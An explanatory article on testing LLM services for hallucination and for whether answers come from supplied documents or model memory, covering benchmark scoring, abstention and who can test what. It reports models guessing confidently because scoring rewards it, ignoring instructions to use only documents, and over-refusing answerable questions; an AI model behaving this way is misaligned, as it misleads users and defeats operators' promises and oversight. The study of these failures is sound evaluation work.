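# Testing AI platforms for hallucination and knowledge reliance before release, and who oversees the testing

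## What are hallucination and knowledge reliance, and who can test for them?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible statement presented as fact that is false or not supported by the supplied source. The term is used mainly for large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train LLMs chiefly to predict patterns in language, and a sentence can fit those patterns and still be wrong. Training and scoring that reward guessing over admitting ignorance make hallucination more likely. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists hallucination among five common risks to consider before an LLM application is released.

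Knowledge reliance is the degree to which an LLM's answer draws on what the model learned in training or on documents supplied with the question. It matters wherever an organisation has promised that answers will come from particular documents. Testers can examine both hallucination and knowledge reliance before release, but the company that trained the model has some of the evidence, and the organisation that runs the service has much of the rest.

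### How a model answers from documents

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what text the model produces. The facts stored in the weights are the model's parametric knowledge, or memory. This memory becomes outdated because, as the survey *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) points out, a model on its own cannot take in new information once training ends. The usual remedy is to put the new information in the context, the text that the model receives with a question, including instructions and any documents.

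Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates this. The operator of the service keeps a store of documents, called the knowledge base. For each question, a search component called the retriever selects the passages that look most relevant, and the model writes an answer from the question and those passages. Without retrieval, a model with weights θ gives answer y to question x with probability P(y | x; θ). Retrieval adds a set of documents D, and the probability becomes P(y | x, D; θ). The probability still depends on θ, so the model can still use what it learned in training as well as the documents.

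IMDA compares RAG to a student in an open-book exam, who can fail by opening the wrong chapter, or by misreading or ignoring the right one. A student can also answer correctly without opening the book, which can't be detected from the mark.

The benefits chatbot is an invented example. A public agency pays housing and childcare benefits, and an operator has built it a chatbot on a model bought from a developer. The chatbot's knowledge base holds 300 policy entries, each stating one rule, and agency staff edit them when policy changes. The agency has promised claimants that the chatbot will answer only from the current entries. If no entry covers a question, the chatbot should abstain (decline to answer, for instance with "I don't know") and refer the claimant to a caseworker.

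The closest real parallel is *Know Or Not*, in which Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) assembled test questions for chatbots on four areas of Singapore's public policy: immigration, pensions, health insurance and driver education. They picked public policy because tolerance for error there is low, so a chatbot should either answer correctly or abstain. They count only an explicit refusal as abstention, so any attempt to supply the information is a failure to abstain, even if the information is accurate.

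### Two kinds of hallucination

Suppose a claimant asks the benefits chatbot where to appeal a decision, and it directs her to the Benefits Review Tribunal, which does not exist. The chatbot has made a false statement about the world.

Another claimant asks how soon he must report a pay rise. The retriever finds the right entry, which sets a deadline of 14 days. The chatbot gives this deadline but adds that students are exempt. The entry mentions no exemption, so it does not support that claim, even if the claim is true.

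To catch the error about the tribunal, a tester needs knowledge from outside the system, such as an answer key prepared by agency staff. The tester can catch the unsupported claim about the exemption just by comparing the answer with the entry. An answer's groundedness is the share of its claims that the supplied documents support. Here they support one of the two claims, so groundedness is 50 percent. IMDA recommends accuracy tests where an expected answer exists and grounding tests where it does not.

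Researchers often label the two kinds of hallucination factuality and faithfulness, though these labels are not fully settled. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts hallucinations into these two kinds, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) treats the distinction as one of the most basic in the field.

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose defining hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or its context, whether or not it is true. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. By late 2024 that answer is wrong, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In their other example, a document places the 2024 Games on Mars, the user asks where the Games took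 place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true, but they count it as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. They separate hallucination from factuality because the remedies differ. Teaching a model to abstain reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, while retrieval supplies knowledge that the model lacks.

This scheme is sensible for a developer trying to find out what went wrong inside a model, but it suits the benefits agency badly. An operator that has bought a model usually cannot inspect its training data, and so cannot apply a definition that depends on that data. A claimant who receives last year's rule is misinformed in either case. IMDA's broader definition, which covers errors about both universal facts and specific documents, is more workable for testing a finished service.

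Another definition, in *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), counts a statement that no training example supports as a hallucination even if it happens to be correct, on the grounds that the model's reasoning has failed. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions with a scoring method, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the definition of hallucination behind a benchmark shapes what it measures. Two suppliers that quote hallucination rates may therefore be measuring different things.

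Hallucination also has a formal definition, which leads to the often-repeated conclusion that it is inevitable. Cossio sets out the argument. Let f be a function that assigns the one correct output to every possible input, and let h[i] be a model after stage i of its training. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage, there is at least one input s for which h[i](s) differs from f(s). The proof works by listing the model's successive states, pairing each with an input, and constructing an f that differs from each state's output on its paired input. Such an f can be constructed for any computable model, so every such model hallucinates with respect to at least one possible f.

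The proof is mathematically sound, but it has little bearing on a launch decision. It constructs its "truth" to contradict the model, over an infinite range of inputs, and gives no error rate for questions about 300 policy entries. It also allows only one correct output per input, so an honest "I don't know" counts as an error wherever f has an answer. An agency can conclude that no finite test will certify a model as error-free on every input, and still ask how often the chatbot errs on claimants' questions.

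### When a correct answer is still a fault

A third claimant asks the benefits chatbot how much she may hold in savings. The chatbot answers 16,000 euros, which is correct and matches the entry that the retriever found, so a grader would accept it. But suppose the model drew the figure from its training data, which included old copies of the agency's website, and not from the entry. When the agency lowers the limit to 12,000 euros the next month and updates the entry, the chatbot still answers 16,000.

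The original answer was already a fault because the agency had promised answers from its current entries and this one came from somewhere else, but it was not a hallucination under any of the definitions above. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) makes the related argument that the split between factuality and faithfulness confuses the source of an error with the standard for judging it. Truth and support are standards for judging an answer, while knowledge reliance concerns where the answer came from, which a tester cannot tell from its wording.

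Foo and colleagues discourage letting a model answer from memory, even where it happens to be right, because nobody knows where a model's memory stops being reliable. Their results support this. They removed the relevant fact from the material and asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the question. When the model answered anyway, only 23 to 33 percent of its answers were at least partly correct, depending on the instructions and the retrieval method. Newer models have better memories, so the figure would probably be higher today, but no model can have memorized a change the agency made to a rule after the model's training ended.

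In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) argue that how much a model should rely on its memory rather than the text it is given depends on the task. Copying a sentence from a passage needs no memory, while a literature review needs background knowledge as well as the new papers. They first established what each model's memory contained, then gave it passages that agreed or conflicted with that memory and told it to use only the passage, only memory, or both. Every model they tested drew on both sources even when told to use only one. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its memory than if the passage agreed. When told to use only memory, its accuracy fell from 89.2 percent to 33.7 percent if the passage offered a plausible contradiction.

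Some of those implausible passages were much stranger than a new savings limit (one attributed the grooves on a Martian moon to a dance party), so the 31-point figure doesn't predict how the benefits chatbot will perform. It does show that a model told to use only the documents may not do so.

*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) found the reverse. A model told to answer only from its context received three true but off-topic passages with each question. It abstained in all 147 runs, including on questions it answered correctly with no passages. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without any context and "Not enough information" when the retrieved text didn't contain the answer. Overall, the model was about six points more accurate with no documents than with properly retrieved ones. This strictness makes a general-knowledge assistant less useful, but it is close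 to the behaviour the benefits agency has promised. The agency can address the unnecessary refusals with a better retriever.

The experiments used different models, instructions and passages. Part of the gap between their results probably arises because a contradictory passage contains another answer the model can give, while off-topic text does not. An operator cannot assume that either result applies to its own service and has to measure reliance there.

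A general reliability score won't settle it either. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a test suite from Google, scored 15 models separately on recalling facts from memory and on keeping long answers faithful to a supplied document. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 30.7 percent on memory and 69.9 percent on documents, while OpenAI's o3 got 57.1 percent on memory and 36.2 percent on documents. Both models now have successors, but a buyer who had compared them only on memory would have picked the worse one for the benefits chatbot. Even the document score measures only whether the document supports the answer, not whether the model relied on it, so the 16,000-euro answer would have passed.

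### Who can test what

The model developer, the organisation that trains the underlying model, has access to the training data, the weights and the bare model before anyone builds on it, so it is in the best position to test the model's memory of its training data. The memory test in the FACTS suite, for example, puts 2,104 questions to a model without search tools. The answers are all in Wikipedia, which developers very probably included in training. The developer of the benefits agency's model does not have the 300 entries, the retriever or the operator's instructions, so its scores cover only the model. IMDA suggests that those who build applications use developers' results as a guide to how likely a risk is, and then test the application itself, because that is what reaches the public.

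The platform operator, which builds or runs the service and offers it to users, can test both the whole service and its parts. It can run what IMDA calls output testing, which checks the service's answers without examining how it produced them. It can also run component testing, which examines the parts, for instance by recording which entries the retriever returned for each question. Component testing is useful even when the answers look fine, because an application can give a correct answer after retrieving irrelevant documents. The operator knows less about the bought-in model. It may be unable to find out whether the agency's old web pages were in the training data, so it has to infer reliance on memory from the chatbot's behaviour.

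Operators also choose the model, often with little evidence. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German public administration from the state-owned company Bundesdruckerei, reports that German public bodies rarely base the choice on systematic evaluation and often follow media coverage of new releases or a preference for a domestic supplier. This is an impression from working with such bodies, not a survey finding. The benchmark's tests of 39 models suggest that these shortcuts are unsafe, because no model came top on every criterion and size was a poor predictor of quality.

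An assessor is a tester from outside the organisation whose system is under test. Resaro, a testing firm, has filled this role for a RAG-based search assistant at Singapore Airlines. An assessor's findings depend on its access. If the benefits operator provides only a chat window, the assessor can detect the imaginary tribunal, provided it has the facts to check against. To tell whether the retriever found the entry on savings, it also needs the retrieval records and the entries themselves, and ideally permission to change an entry and repeat the question.

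A supervisor is a public body with legal power to demand evidence or corrections. (Statutes have their own names for all these roles.) It can examine only what its powers cover and, in practice, what others have recorded. It can order an operator to hand over test results, but only if someone ran the test. If the operator did not log which version of the entries the chatbot was using on a given day, the supervisor cannot reconstruct it.

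Much therefore depends on practitioner governance, meaning the rules, records and sign-offs that the people who build and run a platform use to control its release. At the benefits agency, a rule might forbid launch while the chatbot still repeats an old savings limit after staff have edited the entry. The record would hold the questions, the answers, the entries retrieved and the model version. A named official with the authority to refuse release would sign off. IMDA sets no universal pass mark and leaves each organisation to set its own, reasoning that a medical application needs more accuracy than a general enquiry desk. That is fair, but this approach lets the people waiting to launch choose the standard, and outsiders can question their choice only if they wrote it down.

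## How is a model tested for what it knows and for admitting what it does not?

Testers usually measure a model's memory with a closed-book test, in which they ask questions with known answers and give the model no documents or search tool. The model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain. Most well-known tests give an abstention zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits ignorance, even though the benefits agency would much prefer the second model.

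Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026) that this scoring is a main reason hallucination persists. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and the paper puts much of the blame on benchmarks that the whole industry uses. But anyone can check the mathematics, and the code for the experiment is public.

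### Why training produces guesses

In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. The Production Guild of Great Britain uses those initials, but none of the chatbots gave that answer or abstained. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

The first stage of training, pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Falsehoods in that text can cause hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would produce them even from error-free text. Their proof uses the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible statement. The model can therefore be used to classify statements, with those above a certain probability counted as valid and the rest as errors. They prove that the rate at which the model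 writes errors must be at least about twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements.

A model can easily spot an error that breaks a pattern, such as the misspelling "Greatings", because many examples illustrate the spelling rule. But no pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model that has never read a person's birthday cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

The paper estimates how common such gaps are by adapting Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the catch. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20 percent. Likewise, if 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20 percent of birthday questions. Country capitals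 appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

The exact result, which holds with at least 99 percent probability, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, a particular mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text. For birthdays, E is 364, and with a billion training examples the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point. If s is 20 percent and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is therefore about 19 percent. With only a million examples, the third term alone subtracts 12 points, so the simple rule works only for very large training sets.

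The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* rests on the observation that if the training text never answers a question, the correct answer cannot have influenced the model. One can therefore treat that answer as if it were drawn at random after training, in which case the model can do no better than chance at judging it.

Because of the δ term, this does not mean that every finished product must hallucinate. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, but it would predict its training text very poorly, and δ would be large. Later stages of training can push a model in that direction. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

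One-off facts do not explain every hallucination. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real ones are mentioned many times on web pages and in other publications. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. They similarly attribute mistakes in counting letters to the way models process text, in chunks called tokens that hide the individual letters.

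The theory suggests that operators are more likely to find errors by testing facts that appear on few web pages. The name of a country's main housing benefit appears on thousands of pages, while the opening hours of one regional appeals office may appear on only one. A model will probably get the name right but may well invent the hours, so a test made up of well-known facts would miss the problem.

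### How scoring rewards a guess

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Abstentions and wrong answers both earn nothing, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has some chance of being right, as it does on an exam without negative marking.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, an "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points out of 10 because it doesn't help the user, while an answer with factual errors can earn 5 or 6. Developers use scores like these to choose data, methods and finished models, so a technique that makes a model more honest can appear to make it worse. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding another specialist hallucination test would not change this as long as the main rankings still reward guessing.

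On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent wrongly, and abstained on 2.6 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent wrongly, and abstained on 63.2 percent. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini, even though it made nearly four times as many errors.

The standard remedy is to subtract points for errors. Give a correct answer 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L, where L is the penalty. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is:

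p − L(1 − p)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when p − L(1 − p) is greater than 0. Rearranged, the condition is:

p > L/(1 + L)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should always answer. With a penalty of 1 point, it should answer only when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90 percent. A tester can create the same incentive by giving wrong answers zero points and abstentions partial credit. If an abstention earns 0.75 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

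The table applies several scoring rules to two invented models that are each asked 100 questions. The third column shows a model that abstains on every question.

| | Model A | Model B | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 50 / 50 / 0 | 45 / 15 / 40 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| Net score (penalty 1) | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Score with penalty 3 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
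| Wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct | 100% | 27% | 0% |
| Right answers as a share of questions attempted | 50% | 75% | none attempted |

Model A is more accurate but does worse on every other measure. The two models' scores, 50 − 50L and 45 − 15L, are equal when L, the penalty for a wrong answer, is one seventh. Model B is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than one seventh as much harm as a right answer does good.

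Model B may not be good enough, however. If the benefits agency thinks a wrong answer about savings is three times as bad as a right one is good, the penalty is 3, and model B's 15 wrong answers cancel out its 45 right ones. Used without any documents, it would then score the same as a model that never answers, and would be no more useful to the agency than a notice telling claimants to ring a caseworker.

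### Telling the model how it will be scored

Tests traditionally apply the penalty for wrong answers only at the marking stage, without stating it in the model's instructions. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", a test whose instructions state how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are scored. They propose this because some errors do more harm than others. A made-up expansion of an acronym is a nuisance, while a made-up capacity limit for a lift is dangerous. No single hidden penalty suits both cases, but a model given the scoring rules can adjust when it abstains.

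A test in February 2026 put the SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then did a consistency check by judging whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The check is crude, but it makes sense because a model that is making up an answer will often make up a different one the next time.

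The table gives average scores per question. The first figure in each cell is for the model alone, and the second is for the model with the check.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
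| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the rule was not stated, the check lowered every model's accuracy but also removed many errors. Because the net score is the share right minus the share wrong, we can infer that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44 percent of questions to 14 percent, while its accuracy fell by 7 points. A developer that reports only accuracy would have had to reject this improvement. When the rule was stated, the check raised every score in the table.

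The small gains in accuracy come from a change in procedure. When the stated penalty was zero, abstaining would have been pointless, so the researchers changed the check to pick the better of the two answers and never abstain. Net scores rose with the check even when the models did not know the rule, so a penalty rewards caution even when it is hidden from the models.

Stating the scoring rule also tests whether a model can adapt to it. Explaining the scoring in the question was enough to raise Grok 4's net score without the check from 0.02 to 0.22, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was told that errors carried no penalty, so it had been declining some questions it could answer. When OpenAI's two smaller models were both told to make their best guess, their order reversed, with GPT-5-mini getting 21.8 percent right and o4-mini 20.2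 percent.

None of the four larger models adapted well enough to higher penalties for wrong answers. At penalties of 3 and 9, all of them scored below zero without the check and would have done better to abstain on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 percent of the attempted answers were right, although the model had an incentive to answer only when it was more than 75 percent likely to be right. An instruction such as "answer only if you are 90 percent sure" therefore does not guarantee 90 percent accuracy. These models have successors, so an operator should test the one it plans to use.

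Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely name a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. This objection is serious for a general chatbot but weaker for the benefits agency, whose operator writes the instructions that accompany every question and can state the threshold there. The operator should then run the test with exactly those instructions, because a good score under a stated threshold does not show how the model behaves without one.

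Some answers, such as "I would guess 14 days", fall between a firm statement and a refusal. Tests that mark answers only as right, wrong or abstained have no category for them, and Kalai and colleagues would like future tests to handle them. A hedged answer can be more useful than none if the reader heeds the hedge, but a claimant who needs a deadline may write down the number and ignore the hedge.

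Some tests ask the model for a numerical confidence in each answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, compares this confidence with the model's accuracy and reports the mismatch as calibration error. As Kalai and colleagues point out, calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that gave every answer a confidence of zero would have perfect calibration if all its answers were wrong, and the worst possible calibration if they were all right.

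### What the current benchmarks measure

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, produced the closed-book test that deals most directly with abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or discarded the poor ones. For instance, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The developers also checked that the questions were hard enough by trying them on leading models.

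The model gets no documents or tools. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. This is only a partly open rubric, since the instructions don't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. A grader model then sorts each response into one of four classes. If the answer key gives the heating value of coal coke as 24.8, then "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

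With c correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, Artificial Analysis calculates:

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The net score uses a penalty of 1. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to get right and gives the share on which it asserted something false. Models A and B scored 100 and 27 percent on this measure. Readers can easily mistake the hallucination rate for the share of all answers that are false, which is usually much lower.

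When the AA-Omniscience benchmark launched in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, with Claude 4.1 Opus leading at 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Shortly afterwards, Gemini 3 Pro took the lead despite a hallucination rate of 88 percent, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It answered more questions correctly than its rivals but rarely abstained when it lacked the answer. The best score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard for the original questions later reached 44, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

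In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with a new version of 3,000 questions. It warns that the new scores are not comparable with the old ones, because it removed questions that had become too easy. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and accuracy of 79 percent. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, share the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent.

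Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 percent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so it got about 12 percent wrong. It declined or got partly right the remaining 9 percent or so. Its hallucination rate, the share of false answers among the questions it failed to get right, was therefore about 12 out of 21, or 57 percent. It still had the best net score because it failed to get right so few questions overall.

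The hallucination rate of Google's models fell from 88 percent for Gemini 3 Pro to 4 percent a year later, which shows how much abstention can change. The questions also changed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large fall. For the benefits agency, whose chatbot must recognise what it cannot answer, such a model looks better than one with a higher net score. The agency would still need to know how often the model answers at all. On the old question set, the lowest hallucination rate was 1 percent, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that can hold only a small fraction of the knowledge of the large ones and presumably declined nearly every question.

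A model can also improve on one measure while getting worse on another. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points on the benchmark over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50 percent. Opus 5 answered more often when it was uncertain, and its extra correct answers outweighed its extra errors. This is an improvement if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, but it might well be a loss if the penalty for a wrong answer is 3.

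Artificial Analysis also includes the results in its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models. Accuracy on the test makes up 10 percent of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5 percent. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues want, since abstention now affects a headline score. But the formula can lower a model's score when it answers one more question correctly. Suppose a model gives 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions out of 100, and then turns one abstention into a right answer. Its hallucination rate rises from 57 to 60 percent, because the same 12 errors are now a share of 20 questions it did not answer correctly instead of 21. It gains 0.10 index points for accuracy and loses 0.14 for hallucination, a net loss of about 0.04 points.

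SimpleQA Verified has gone in the opposite direction. Google made this set of 1,000 questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting the answer key. Google's score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model gets right. A low value for either one pulls this kind of average down. Model A would score 50 and model B about 56, so the score gives some reward for abstaining.

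The research group Epoch AI runs the same questions but reports plain accuracy. Since 27 August 2026 it has also told models to guess, with an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test." Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* explains that without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 percent of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 percent, so their scores reflected willingness to answer as much as knowledge. The instruction cut the average share of refusals from 15 percent to under 1 percent.

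This is a reasonable way to measure knowledge, and is in effect an open rubric with a penalty of zero, but the scores no longer show whether a model admits ignorance. Google's figure and Epoch AI's figures from before and after August are not comparable, even though all three can be labelled SimpleQA Verified.

Every question in these two benchmarks has an answer. Real users also ask questions that have none, or that leave out a necessary detail. A claimant might ask "How much will I get?" without giving her income. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) combines 20 datasets of such questions, including ones with false premises, missing details and answers that nobody knows. Extra training in reasoning tended to make models of that time worse at abstaining. These questions are probably closer to what a benefits chatbot is asked every day than obscure facts about coal coke are.

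A count of abstentions also does not show whether the model abstained on the right questions. Suppose two models would each get 60 of 100 questions right if they had to answer them all, and each declines 20. The first declines only questions it would have got wrong, so it gets 60 right and 20 wrong. The second declines at random, so on average it gets 48 right and 32 wrong. The Refusal Index, another proposal from 2025, aims to measure this difference. It is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. A high value means that the model mainly refuses questions it would have got wrong, however many it refuses overall.

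The SimpleQA results for GPT-5-mini allow a rough comparison between its accuracy on questions it chose to answer and on those it declined. When allowed to abstain, it attempted about 37 percent of the questions and got 43 percent of those right. When told to guess, it attempted nearly all the rest, but the share of all questions it answered correctly rose by only 5.8 points. It therefore got roughly 9 percent of the previously declined questions right, so it had chosen fairly well which ones to decline. An operator can make the same comparison for any model by running a test twice, once allowing abstention and once telling the model to guess.

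### What developers disclose

Developers usually publish a system card, also called a model card, with a new model to describe it and the tests they ran on it. The cards that Kalai and colleagues cite report hallucination in different ways. OpenAI's 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini reported that o4-mini answered more than three quarters of the SimpleQA questions incorrectly. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 used a net score with a penalty of 1. Google's 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave results on several benchmarks that offer no credit for abstaining. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 later that year used plain accuracy on SimpleQA, which is not how the benchmark's designers intended it to be used.

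A model's card is good evidence of progress within one family of models, provided the developer ran the same test on the old and new models. Kalai and colleagues cite the cards for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to support their statement that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Comparing models from different developers is harder. One company's accuracy can't be compared directly with another's net score, and a "hallucination rate" may be a percentage of all questions, of attempted questions, or only of the questions the model failed to get right.

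A buyer can avoid much of this by asking for the number of right, wrong, partly right and declined answers. All the scores in this section, except calibration error and the Refusal Index, can be calculated from those counts. The buyer can then apply a penalty for wrong answers that suits its own service. If a developer gives only accuracy and a net score with a penalty of 1, accuracy minus the net score is the share of wrong answers.

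The buyer also needs to know what the developer or the testing company tested. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 at its highest effort setting and 64 two settings lower. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 had fallen back to an older model, Opus 4.8, on 9 percent of the benchmark's questions, so the published score was for a combination of two models. An operator that uses a lower effort setting, or a version without the same fallback, is buying something slightly different from what was tested.

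The benefits agency could not work out its chatbot's error rate even from complete figures for the right configuration. The benchmark questions are deliberately hard, so the scores probably overstate how often a model fails on common questions, but they may understate how often it fails on obscure local rules that hardly appear in the training text. Performance also varies by subject. When AA-Omniscience launched, models from three different companies led in the six subject areas, and general ability was a poor guide to reliability. Old questions may also be in the training data, and grader models make mistakes.

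These scores are best used to draw up a shortlist. The operator can then run a closed-book test on each candidate by turning the 300 policy entries into questions and asking them without supplying the entries. It should state the scoring rule in the instructions and include some questions that have no answer. Wrong answers will show which rules the model tends to invent. Each right answer shows that the model has a version of the rule in memory, which it may keep repeating after the agency changes the entry.

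The scoring formula also shows why a closed-book test is not enough for this agency, which has promised that the chatbot will never answer from memory, however confident the model is. That promise makes the penalty L infinite, so the confidence required to answer, L/(1 + L), approaches 100 percent. No model is that certain of anything it remembers, so a chatbot that never answered from memory would abstain on every closed-book question. To find out whether the chatbot behaves as promised in service, the operator has to supply the documents and then change or remove them.

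## How can an operator tell whether an answer came from the documents or from the model's memory?

To find out where an answer came from, the operator has to change the documents and see whether the answer changes too. It can withhold every document, remove only the entry that holds the answer, or alter that entry. The operator cannot rely on the answer's wording, because the benefits chatbot's 16,000-euro answer matched the policy entry even though it came from the model's memory. Checking each claim against the documents exposes unsupported claims but does not show where a supported claim came from.

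### Asking with no documents

The baseline is a closed-book test with one question for each policy entry. The chatbot's normal instructions tell the model to answer only from documents, so for this test the operator replaces them with a plain request for the best answer. Otherwise the model may decline questions it could have answered from memory.

When a deployed model answers correctly about a rule, the answer very probably came from the rule's entry in the documents if the model got the rule wrong or abstained when tested without them. If it got the rule right in that test, the correct answer is no evidence that it used the entry.

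In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) ran this no-document baseline alongside three commercial RAG products on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 28.6 percent correctly without documents. OpenAI's RAG product, which used the same model but could search a collection of web pages, answered 94.8 percent correctly. At least 66 percent of the questions were therefore answered correctly only with the documents. On most of the rest, a correct answer could have come from either the documents or the model's memory.

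One correct reply is weak evidence that a model has a fact in its memory, because the reply may be a guess. Sun and colleagues counted a fact as part of a model's memory only if the model gave the same answer to several rewordings of the question and rejected the alternative. The benefits operator could likewise ask about the savings limit in three or four ways.

The baseline also prevents mistakes in interpreting later tests. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) reports that several small models almost never gave the true author of a book after reading a false statement about who wrote it. They appeared to favor the text over their memory, but they could not name the author without the false statement either, so they had no memory of the correct answer for the text to override.

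### Removing the answer

A leave-one-out test removes the fact needed for a question and checks whether the system still answers. Foo and colleagues automated it in KnowOrNot, a free software library, which works as follows:

1. A language model breaks the source documents into single facts.
2. The model writes one question and answer from each fact.
3. The software discards questions that resemble one another too closely, so that only one fact answers each remaining question.
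4. For each question, the software removes the matching fact and builds the context from what is left.
5. The model under test responds, and a grader model records whether it abstained. If it answered, the grader compares the answer with the removed fact.

In symbols, the context for question i is

C(i) = f(KB − (Q(i), A(i)))

where KB is the knowledge base, Q(i) and A(i) are the question and its answer, and f is the retrieval method. If the filtering in step 3 worked, nothing in C(i) supplies the answer, and the only correct response is to abstain. Nobody has to read each answer and judge whether the documents support it, which makes the test cheap to repeat.

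Foo and colleagues ran it on 331 questions: 135 on immigration, 112 on pensions, 55 on driver education and 29 on health insurance. They tested GPT-4o, varying its instructions and how it received documents.

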